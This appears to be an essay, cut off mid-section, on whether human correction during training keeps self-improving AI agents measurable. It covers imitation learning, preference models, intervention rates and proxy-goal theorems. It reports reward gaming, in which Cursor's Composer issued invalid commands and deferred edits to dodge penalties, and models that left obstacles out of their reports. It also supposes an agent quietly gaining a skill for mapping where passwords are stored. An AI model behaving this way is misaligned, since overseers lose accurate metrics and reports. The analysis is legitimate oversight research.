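# Human correction during training as a way to keep a self-improving AI system measurable

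## The question and the terms it needs

Developers of machine-learning systems often correct them during training. A rater marks which of two answers is better, an engineer rejects a change to a program, or an operator takes over from a robot, and the training process uses each judgement to change what the system does next. Developers can also keep these judgements as a record of where the system went wrong and how often. That record is useful for oversight, but it is less clear whether it remains enough once the system helps to improve itself.

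A coding agent is a language model wrapped in software that lets it read files, run commands and edit programs. Suppose a company uses one to work on its payment system. Engineers review each change the agent proposes, accept or reject it, and explain the rejections. Every week the company trains the agent on their decisions. The agent also modifies itself. When a task goes badly, it rewrites its own search tool or adds a note to its memory file, and it keeps the edits that raise its success rate.

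Suppose that in the first month the engineers reject 30 of every 100 changes, and in the sixth month 10. They have learned something real. They know which mistakes the agent used to make and which of those have become rare, and they know that its work now gets past them more often. (Getting past them is a weaker thing than being right. Of the agents that OpenAI's researchers use, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can hold mistakes that take people a good deal of effort to put right.)

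Now suppose the rewritten search tool helps the agent find the right file in the payment code and also makes it very good at mapping unfamiliar computer systems, including where passwords are stored. Nobody asks the agent to do this mapping, so it doesn't appear in any proposed change for an engineer to accept or reject. The rejection rate would be 10 in 100 with or without the new ability.

The agent is imaginary, but real systems have its parts. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field up to November 2026, describes several agents that edit their own tools and memory and keep the edits for later use. One of them, AIDE², ran unattended for eight days and found seven improvements without changing its underlying model.

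### Correction and self-improvement

Interactive correction means human feedback, given while a system is still learning, that changes what it learns next. It can be an intervention, a rating, a comparison between outputs or a revised goal. An engineer who repairs the agent's work by hand improves the payment system but does not correct the agent, because her repairs don't feed into its training.

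Self-improvement means a lasting change to a system's weights, memory, tools, code or training process that the system itself produced or selected. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Requiring the change to be lasting excludes much of what is called self-improvement. For example, Huxiu points out that a model that spends longer on one problem and gets it right is still the same model when the next problem arrives.

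*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts this formally by defining an agent at time t as a pair, Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ). Here θ is the model's weights and Σ is its scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. Improvement takes two steps. First, the agent runs on some tasks, which produces a learning signal, such as a test result, a critique of its own work or a proposed edit. Then an update rule uses that signal to change θ or Σ, which gives Aₜ₊₁. Anything the agent keeps only during a task, such as a half-finished plan, is not part of θ or Σ, so changing it does not count as improvement.

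*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more narrowly. The process must run without ongoing human annotation or manual correction, and each round must build on the last. By that definition, the coding agent is not self-improving while engineers correct it every week, so the question of how their corrections affect oversight could hardly arise. The wider definition is more useful here. Companies also disagree about the term. According to Mint, some use "recursive self-improvement" whenever AI contributes to the next model, and others only when AI does the whole job alone.

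One reason Yang and colleagues give for leaving people out is that human feedback may no longer carry enough information to improve models as they approach human ability in a field. If so, oversight would suffer too, because the engineers' verdicts would become a less reliable measure of the agent just as its ability approached theirs.

### Metrics, proxies and what counts as measurable

A metric is any quantity computed from a system's behaviour, such as the share of its changes that engineers reject. A proxy is a metric that stands in for what people want and is used to train or select the system. For example, the pass rate on automated tests is a proxy for working software if the company trains the agent to pass those tests or uses the rate to choose between versions, but it is only a metric if the company just looks at it.

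One metric can capture much of what a model can do and still leave out what overseers most need. In OpenAI's November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist argues that all laboratories should report perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word or word fragment in a text (lower is better). OpenAI measures it on text that it keeps out of training. The logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to produce major results in mathematics, which nobody could have predicted from the number alone. The essay also concedes that letting a model reason step by step before it answers greatly increases what it can do but does not change its perplexity.

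A behaviour is measurable when overseers have a procedure that would reveal an important change in time to act on it. The coding agent's rate of bad changes is measurable for as long as the engineers can recognise a bad change. Its skill at mapping unfamiliar computer systems is not measurable, because the engineers have no reason to think of testing it, although a security team could probably write a decent test. Whether a behaviour is measurable therefore depends on the overseers' situation as much as on the system, and an unmeasurable behaviour can often be made measurable.

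Keeping fuller records does not always solve the problem. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, observe that an audit of past logs works only if the auditors' procedure can identify what happened. Another round of the same kind of review helps catch faults that reviewers missed through ordinary human error, but not faults of a kind they do not understand.

### Correcting a system and measuring it

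Correcting a system, which changes it, is easy to confuse with measuring it, which reveals something about it, because a single verdict can do both. When an engineer rejects a change, she alters what the agent will learn and adds an entry to the record.

Correction and measurement can happen separately. A company can train on a million ratings that nobody ever tabulates, which corrects the system a great deal but measures almost nothing. It can also measure the agent with a test and never use the results in training. Manheim and Homewood draw a related distinction between control, which acts before or during operation to prevent failures, and oversight, which often detects and remedies them. Their terms do not map exactly onto correction and measurement, but their point that oversight meant to prevent harm needs some means of control also applies here, since finding a fault prevents nothing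 unless somebody can then act.

People have long combined the roles of correcting a self-improving system and measuring it. EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat developed around the early 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. According to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the results and weeded out rules that led nowhere. Having one user do both presumably worked because that person could still follow what the program was doing.

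### What a system can change

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. This matters in practice to overseers because who can see or undo a change depends on where it is made.

A change to the weights is the hardest to interpret. The old and new versions of a large model differ in billions of numbers, and an engineer cannot tell what the change does by inspecting them, so she has to run the model and observe its behaviour. Ren and colleagues describe such updates as slow and costly, with stable effects across all of a model's behaviour. The system usually contributes by generating the data or judgements for a conventional training run. Having a model edit its own weights directly is still experimental. Huxiu reports that one such method raised a mid-sized model's score on unseen mathematics problems by 6.6 percentage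 points, while small models gained nothing or got worse.

Changes to the software and memory around the model are quicker to make and easier to reverse. The engineers can compare the rewritten search tool with the old one line by line and put the old one back, but they may not understand the consequences of the change. Manheim and Homewood single out code written by language models as a case where real-time human oversight is not meaningful, since even the people developing a complex program often do not know what a given change will do to it. They allow that tests or formal guarantees can do better.

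The agent can also change the process that builds its successor, while itself possibly staying the same. In a September 2026 post, OpenAI breaks that process into steps: researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the ideas that work to a main training run. If the coding agent moves from payment software to this work, the engineers' record still describes the agent they have been correcting, but it contains nothing about the next model, which does not exist yet. If the agent also writes the evaluations, it influences both what is measured and how it is measured. The agent may also get better at producing improvements, an "improver gain" that task scores may not reflect.

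### Losing a value and gaining an ability

Worries about unmeasured change take two forms, and arguments often slide from one to the other without notice.

A system may lose something that people value. The GPT-6.2 models are a recent, mild example. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that they were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work. OpenAI could test for this because people could say in advance that they wanted frank reports.

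A system may also gain an ability that nobody tracks, such as the coding agent's skill at finding passwords. The payment software is still as good as before, so users have nothing to complain about, and nobody can specify in advance what to look for. In the OpenAI essay on perplexity, the author expects further transformative abilities at lower perplexity, does not know what they will be, and grants that "we may not be testing for them today."

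The slide from one worry to the other usually starts when a proxy no longer measures what it was meant to measure. If an agent learns to pass the tests without fixing the program, that is evidence that its training has drifted from what the engineers want. It reveals little about what else the agent can do, so it doesn't follow that the agent may be hiding a dangerous skill. A startling new skill doesn't show that training has drifted either, because an agent can acquire one and still do exactly what the engineers ask. Evidence for one worry therefore needs a separate argument before it can support the other. The remedies also differ. Overseers can guard against a loss by testing for each thing they value, but they need a way to notice differences they did not list if they are to catch an unforeseen gain.

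### The claims to test

The case for relying on human correction rests on the claim that it supports oversight, meaning that people who keep correcting a system know more about it, and can do more about it, than people who have stopped. This could be true of the coding agent's everyday work without being true of its password-finding.

The opposing claim worth testing is that a system can improve in ways that escape every metric its overseers are using at the time. If the claim covered every possible metric, no experiment could test it, because the improvement could never be detected.

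The remaining claim is that some monitors would detect changes that the metrics miss. Candidates include tests that developers keep entirely outside the improvement process, and comparisons of successive versions that aren't limited to a preset list of differences. To work in practice, such a monitor has to detect a change before the next version replaces the one under study.

### How far self-improvement has gone

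Self-improvement in the wide sense used here is ordinary practice at the leading laboratories by late 2026, but full automation is not. Anthropic says that its model Claude leads 26% of its model research and development. Mint reports that by this Anthropic means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction under human supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, with figures up to October, reports that the company's agents succeed unaided at nearly half of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and calls people "still central to AI development". OpenAI told Fortune (2026) in September that "people still set our research priorities", and that people judge the results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Agents seldom did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving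 AI* (2026).

In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that most of the speed-up came from AI. Human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative. The estimate also relies on Anthropic's own benchmark index, which covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes.

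People disagree about how much all this matters. Toner, Beers and colleagues found in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers expect full automation and less human control over AI, while others see a mundane extension of existing software. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks and greatly overstate what agents achieve in real research.

The companies' own thresholds have nonetheless begun to constrain them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, assesses self-improvement, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has released to the public at its "High" level for that ability. At the end of that month, OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable AI systems may become. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI's first condition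 for passing the initial threshold would be that developers show they can monitor their systems' behaviour well enough.

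## How corrections enter training and what they record

A developer who must show it can monitor a system will usually start with its existing records, many of which come from corrections. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, users push back against the agent's output in nearly half of turns. How much overseers can learn from a correction depends on its form. People can take over from a system, score what it does, choose between two of its outputs, or use it and fix its output.

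### Taking over

The simplest way to teach a machine a task is to record an expert doing it and train the machine to copy, which roboticists call behaviour cloning. But the recordings contain only the situations an expert gets into. A car trained on a good driver's recordings has no examples of being half off the road, so once it drifts it has nothing to copy, and one small error leads to others.

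Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show how bad this can get in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the copy has a probability ε of picking a different action from the expert in the situations the expert meets. The copy's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple that gap.

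Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner acts and the expert supplies the answers:

1. Train a first policy (a rule for choosing actions) on the expert's own runs.
2. Let that policy run, and save the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier ones, train a new policy on the whole set, and return to step 2.

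After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1).

Here J(π) is the learner's total cost and J(π*) is the expert's. The term ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy available, measured over the situations that the successive learners reached. The O(1) term does not grow with the length of the task. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover from a mistake in a few steps, u is small and the learner's extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than plain copying's.

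A DAgger log pairs each situation with the expert's action, so it measures how often the learner disagrees with the expert in situations that the learner's own actions led to. It is unusually good for oversight because the expert labels every saved situation, so a fault can show up as a disagreement without anyone having to notice it first. But labeling takes a lot of the expert's time, and the record is no better than the expert.

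Most later systems use less of the expert's time. In a variant called HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes control only when it does badly, so the log has corrections only where the person saw a reason to step in. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) combined such takeovers with trial and error in a system called HIL-SERL, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. They first recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations of each task and trained a classifier to judge from camera images whether an attempt had succeeded. The robot then practised, with success as its reward, while an operator stood ready to take over with a 3D mouse. The system stored the operator's actions in both a memory of demonstrations and a memory of the robot's recent experience, but stored the robot's own actions only in the second. Each round of training drew equally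 from the two memories, which gave the corrections extra weight.

The tasks included pushing a memory card into its slot, fitting a timing belt and flipping an object in a pan. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, after which the robot succeeded in every test trial, usually 100 per task. Policies that only imitated people averaged 49.7% success, although on most tasks they had received about as many corrections. Luo and colleagues also trained the robot on three tasks without live corrections, using ten times the usual number of demonstrations to compensate. Success fell to 48% on the memory card and to zero on a car dashboard, but stayed at 100% on the flipping task.

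Luo and colleagues define the intervention rate as the share of time steps in an attempt during which the operator has control, averaged over the last 20 attempts. It fell to zero as training went on, which they take as a sign of improvement, and the test trials support this. The falling rate alone would be weak evidence, because the operators planned to step in often at the start and less later. Operators' behavior also affects success rates recorded during training. Luo and colleagues point out that the HG-DAgger robots looked better in training than they were, because operators kept rescuing them. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which re-tests HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on five real tasks, reports a robot's unaided success separately from the help it received.

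The automated check for success is another source of error. Luo, Bai and colleagues note in their survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) that even an automated check on whether a robot has grasped something can miss what its sensors do not detect, and that training can then reinforce the mistake.

### Scoring behaviour as it happens

People can often judge how well a task is done even when it is too hard for them to demonstrate. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe TAMER, in which a trainer watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval, for instance by pressing a button. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the score the trainer would give to action a in situation s, and it normally takes the action with the highest predicted score. In *TAMER* (2008), Knox and Stone reported that agents playing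 Tetris cleared more than 50 lines on average by their third game, learning about ten times faster than the best agents without a trainer.

TAMER's log contains situations, actions and scores, but many of the scores are zero because the trainer gave no feedback. TAMER does not update on a zero, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may have left satisfied. Anyone who reads such a log for oversight cannot tell which happened either, so it would be a mistake to count a zero as approval.

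Scores are hard to interpret because a person's score for an action can depend on how the agent behaved earlier. TAMER treats a score as a judgment of the action alone. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people score this way. Online workers trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing some green squares, rating each step on a slider from −50 to 50. For two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the worker's group. In the third round every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. The first step of that route received an average score of +9.8 from workers whose dog had behaved badly, −18.3 from those whose dog had behaved passably, and −10.8 from those whose dog had behaved well. Only the first group differed reliably from the others.

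MacGlashan and colleagues explain this with the advantage function,

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

Q is the value of taking action a now and then carrying on as usual, and V is the value of carrying on as usual. Suppose three routes are worth 2, 5 and 10. If the dog always takes the worst route, switching to the middle one has an advantage of 5 − 2 = 3 and deserves praise. If it always takes the best route, switching to the middle one has an advantage of 5 − 10 = −5. Once the dog reliably takes the best route, that route has an advantage of zero, so a trainer who scores this way will stop praising that choice.

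They built a learning method, COACH, on this reading. Leaving aside its handling of delays, COACH changes the policy's parameters θ by α f ∇log π(a|s), where f is the score and α sets the size of the step, so praise makes an action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. A wheeled robot learned five behaviours with COACH in under two minutes each. TAMER had trouble with some of them, and in one constructed case praise made it unlearn a behaviour. The robot had received many rapid rewards for standing still. A single further reward was so much smaller that it lowered the predicted score for standing still, and the robot drove off. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can settle on inferior behaviour under three plausible styles of feedback, and proposed a variant that they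 prove converges under all three.

Live scores measure behaviour against what the trainer has come to expect. An overseer could therefore see a steady average score for six months even if the agent had improved greatly, because the trainer's standards may have risen just as fast.

### Choosing between outputs

Developers of language models often avoid the moving standard by showing a rater two answers to the same question and asking which is better. In the usual method they fit a reward model, which gives each answer a number r, so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

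P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and an answer whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. Training is "online" when they keep collecting comparisons of the current model's answers. As in DAgger, they do this because old comparisons cover the answers an old model gave.

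The log holds the question, the two answers and the choice. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would change none of the predicted choices. Comparisons therefore measure which answer a rater likes more, not whether either is good. If a new version beats the old one 70% of the time, raters prefer it, but the result won't show a fault that both versions share. Raters may also prefer an answer that misleads them. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a preference gives the model little indication of why an answer fell short or how to fix it. An overseer reading the log also gets little indication of either.

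### Learning from users after release

Dong and colleagues train a code-completion tool at Tencent on what users do with its suggestions. Their system, Echo, records the code on either side of the cursor when the tool makes a suggestion. While those two blocks stay in place and the cursor stays between them, the user is still working on the code between them. When she moves elsewhere, Echo takes whatever she has left there as the right answer. A second language model trims it to the length of a single suggestion, and filters remove broken code and stored passwords. The developers then train the tool to produce the trimmed code from the surrounding text.

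The share of suggestions that Tencent's own developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months, with 50,000 such examples and several rounds of work on the filters and the mix of data. Outside users accepted 37.6% of suggestions from the Echo model and 25.0% from its predecessor. The log pairs the tool's proposal with the code the user kept. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this code may be a temporary compromise, such as a quick hack. It may also contain a bug the user missed, in which case the tool learns the bug and the acceptance rate does not reveal it.

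Acceptance rates can also rise because a tool makes fewer suggestions. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes Cursor Tab, a completion tool that its makers retrain on user reactions every one and a half to two hours. The retrained tool showed 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). They benefited from having fewer bad suggestions to dismiss, but the tool had mostly learned when not to make one. At Tencent, the share of all code that came from the tool also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so fewer suggestions can't fully explain the higher acceptance rate there. *Position* calls a deployment "measurable" if some such evaluative signal remains available after release. This is a much weaker condition than having a procedure that would reveal an important change in time.

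Cursor, the company behind Tab, applies the same approach to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle (Daily Dose of Data Science dates the paper to March 2026). Cursor serves a version of the model to users, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it, as often as every five hours. In a trial against the earlier version, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

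Composer twice learned to exploit the way Cursor kept its log. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail and avoided the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues caught this by monitoring how often the model made edits, and changed the reward. They argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when real users are involved than in a simulated test, and that each attempt becomes a bug report. That seems right for tricks that annoy users or change a metric someone is monitoring, which is roughly what happened with the questions.

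Corrections can also alter an agent's behavior without changing its weights. *TellOnce* (2026) presents a system that turns a user's correction into a written rule, decides whether the rule applies to one project or to all, and where possible adds an automatic check that blocks the forbidden action. An overseer can read these rules, unlike a weight update, but they cover only the requirements that users state.

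Corrections can also be written guidance. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a test for other AI systems over several rounds. After five rounds, they split one run into two copies. A person advised the agent in one and left it alone in the other, and the advised copy ended with the harder test. Comparing the copies measures what the corrections added, which an ordinary log cannot do because it has no uncorrected copy. In separate training experiments, Li and colleagues used simulated people, so a log from that training would show how well the agent satisfies the simulation.

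### Why a falling intervention rate is ambiguous

Whatever form the corrections take, overseers tend to watch how often people make them. That number depends on the system's faults and also on people noticing them. If every intervention answers a real fault, and people act on every fault they notice, then

interventions = faults × recognition rate.

Suppose engineers watching the payment company's coding agent stop it 10 times an hour in the first month and 2 times an hour in the sixth. The company also plants known faults in the agent's work and finds that the engineers catch 80% of them in the first month and 40% in the sixth. Dividing interventions by the catch rate gives 12.5 real faults an hour in the first month and 5 in the sixth. The agent improved by a factor of 2.5, so the fivefold drop in interventions overstates its progress. Meanwhile, the faults that the engineers missed rose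 from 2.5 an hour to 3.

The accuracy of the correction depends on how many faults are planted and how closely they resemble real ones. If the engineers caught 40 of 100 in the sixth month, the true recognition rate could plausibly lie between 30% and 50%, which puts the real faults between about 4 and 6.7 an hour. Poor resemblance is a more serious problem. Engineers may catch a planted typing error every time and a subtle flaw in the handling of refunds almost never, so a set of planted typing errors would make them look far more reliable than they are. *SWE-Touch* (2026) shows one way to make planted faults realistic, though it tests agents rather than people. It finds the parts of a program that matter most for a task, writes a small, plausible but wrong edit near them, and inserts it as if a user had made it, just when the agent reaches that code. In 63.3% of the runs that failed, the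 agent left the wrong code in place. A company could use the same method to test its reviewers. Neither Cursor's post nor Echo gives a recognition rate for users, so nobody can convert their figures into numbers of faults.

The assumptions behind the equation can also fail. People may notice a fault and not correct it, or interrupt when nothing is wrong. Another program may also correct the fault before a person does. *Wink* (2026) describes an automated watcher that detects when a coding agent is going wrong and redirects it. In a controlled trial on live traffic, engineers intervened less per session when the watcher was running. An overseer who looked only at human interventions might mistake this for an improvement in the underlying model.

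### How people supervise coding agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best public evidence on how supervision changes with use. Anthropic studied how much autonomy users give agents and how that changes as users gain experience. It used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse millions of interactions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and with models that customers access through its public API.

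Blockchain News reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by around 750 sessions the figure was above 40%. Over the same progression, interruptions rose from about 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work between a user's messages. Experienced users seem to have moved from checking each step to watching and stepping in. The rise in interruptions doesn't show that the agent was making more mistakes, because someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens and has less need to interrupt.

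Inside Anthropic, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). The higher success rate makes the decline in interventions look like real progress. Without it, the drop of nearly 40% could equally mean that the engineers had relaxed their oversight.

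The longest stretches of unattended work also grew. According to jc-aiwiki, the top 0.1% of turns lasted under 25 minutes in late September and over 45 minutes in early January, though the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause. Part of the shift may also come from users changing their settings. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, and Anthropic cautions that users may just be adjusting the product to their taste as they get to know it (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026, copied by The Greek Courier).

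The approval figures are also subject to a selection effect. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them in February. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged around five a day or more, so the experienced group consists of very heavy users, who may have been more willing than others to let the agent run from the start.

Approving every action by hand does not guarantee careful review either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention to what they approve. A log of those clicks would record every action as reviewed even as the recognition rate fell.

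### The chance of catching a rare behaviour

The share of work that people review and the share of faults they recognise also determine whether they will ever see something rare. Let p be the chance that a behaviour occurs in one episode of work, q the share of episodes that someone reviews, and r the chance that a reviewer who sees the behaviour recognises it as a problem. The chance of catching it in any one episode is pqr, so the chance of catching it at least once in n episodes is

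1 − (1 − pqr)ⁿ.

Suppose a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 episodes, and reviewers check 5% of episodes and recognise the problem half the time when they see it. Over 100,000 episodes, the behaviour would occur about ten times, and the chance that anyone catches it would be about 22%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 1.2 million episodes at the same rate of review. If people reviewed every episode, the chance over the original 100,000 would be above 99%.

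These figures are optimistic in two ways. The formula treats each sighting as independent, but a reviewer who misses the problem once will probably miss it again. If r = 0.5 means that half of all reviewers would always recognise the behaviour and the other half never would, and one person reviews everything, the chance of catching it is about 50% however many episodes she reviews. The formula also assumes that the system stays the same for all n episodes, which may not be true when there is a new version every few hours, as at Cursor. If 20 versions share the 100,000 episodes equally and only one of them has the behaviour, reviewing 5% of episodes gives about a 1% chance of catching it.

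When r is zero, the chance is zero however much people review. The payment company could start saving every command its coding agent runs and have engineers read them all. The engineers would see the agent mapping the company's systems, but if they took this for an ordinary search for the right file, they would approve it each time.

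## The case that continuing correction supports oversight

People who keep correcting a system may be far better placed than people who set its goals once and leave it to run, even though more reviewing will not help them find a fault they cannot recognise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) make the most precise argument for this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They use a simple mathematical model to prove that a person who gives a machine a fixed, incomplete goal can end up worse off than before, and that under certain conditions a person who keeps revising the goal will keep gaining.

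### A goal that leaves things out

In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world. A state of the world, s = (s₁, …, s_L), lists the level of each attribute. Her utility U(s) increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also increases with every attribute. Once all the resources are in use, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level.

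The person cannot change the world herself, so she gives a robot a proxy to maximise. The proxy depends on only J of the L attributes, because nobody can write down everything she cares about. The robot then changes the world bit by bit to increase the proxy as much as it can. She knows nothing else about how the robot will behave.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers' proxy covers only revenue and engagement.

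Theorem 2, their main result, is about a proxy that never changes. It assumes that, for any level of utility u, the set of possible states worth at least u to the person is closed and bounded. This roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Under this assumption, the robot will eventually push her utility down to u or lower, however low u is and whichever attributes the proxy covers, provided that some attribute outside the proxy can fall far enough.

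The proof starts with the state that has the highest proxy score among those worth at least u. The robot can give up a little of an attribute that the proxy ignores and use the freed resources to raise one that it counts. This raises the score further, so the robot's best states must be worth less than u. A better optimisation algorithm does not help, because the problem is in the goal. Conversely, if the set of states worth at least u is not always closed and bounded, there is some incomplete proxy that the robot could maximise while the person's utility keeps returning to a certain level.

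A reward model fitted to people's ratings also becomes a fixed proxy once developers stop collecting ratings. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, and their results cover goals learned from human choices. They show that, under conditions they consider natural, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe if it pursues almost any fixed goal about outcomes. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what she wants. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and an agent with suitably limited abilities can be useful.

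### Revising the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell next allow the person to step in at intervals of length δ. Each time, she looks at the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy, keeps the old one, or switches the robot off.

This alone is not enough. The robot might slightly raise one attribute in the proxy while destroying a great deal of something else before her first chance to step in. To guard against the worst case, she should switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an attribute only when this frees resources for the proxy.

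The person now has to choose which attributes to put in the proxy. The choice depends on what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call an attribute's sensitivity,

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is roughly how much utility she gets from spending one more unit of resources on that attribute. Theorem 3 says that she should choose the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, assuming there is no tie for the last place. Then, as long as the world stays close enough to its current state, any change by an efficient robot that raises the proxy also raises her utility. This is because the robot is moving resources from things that matter less to her at the moment to things that matter more. If the world changes too much, the sensitivities change too, and she needs a new proxy.

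Proposition 4 combines these steps. If the robot changes the world at a rate of at most ε, it can move the world by at most εδ between corrections. As long as this keeps the world within the safe neighbourhood, the human gains in every interval. The guarantee lasts until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are tied.

### A worked example

Suppose the recommender system's four attributes cannot go below zero, their squares can sum to at most 100, and the system's value to the designer is the sum of the attributes. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same sum and limit.) The system starts with revenue and engagement at 2 and diversity and well-being at 6, for a value of 16. Each attribute has a sensitivity of 1/(2sᵢ), so the lowest attributes have the highest sensitivity.

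The designer tells the system to maximise revenue plus engagement, and it raises each by 1 a month. At first it can use spare resources, because the sum of the squares starts at only 80. After that, suppose it takes equally from diversity and well-being.

| Month | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
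| 2 | 4 | 5.8 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For three months the proxy and the true value rise together, so the designer has good reason to trust the proxy. By month 5 the gains are gone, and the true value ends up lower than it started. It stops falling at 14.1 only because no attribute can go below zero. With that floor, a fixed proxy covering any three of the attributes would end at 17.3, which is better than the starting value. The unlimited losses in Theorem 2 require an attribute that can fall much further.

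A designer who comes back in month 3 can stop the system at a value of 20, the highest possible. She is a little lucky, because the system happened to take equally from diversity and well-being. If it had taken only from well-being, revenue, engagement and well-being would have tied at about 4.6, and the guarantee would have stopped holding at a value of 19.9.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a method that is sure to reach the best state, but only if the system leaves everything outside the proxy untouched. At each update, the designer puts the most sensitive and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy. In the example, she could start with revenue and diversity, which would both settle at about 5.5 and bring the value to 19.0. She would then choose engagement and well-being, which would settle at about 4.5 and bring the value to 19.9. Two more updates would bring all four attributes to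 5 and the value to 20.

Suppose the designer cannot see the community's well-being. When all four attributes are at 5, she sees a total of 15, although the true value is 20. She keeps updating the proxy, but only among the three attributes she can see, and the system takes resources from the fourth. When well-being has fallen to 3, she sees 16.5 and the true value is 19.5. When it reaches zero, she sees 17.3, which is also the true value. Her records show steady improvement, while the attribute she cannot see becomes the one that most needs correcting. A similar problem can arise when developers train a language model on the preferences of raters who see only part of what it does.

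### What the guarantee needs

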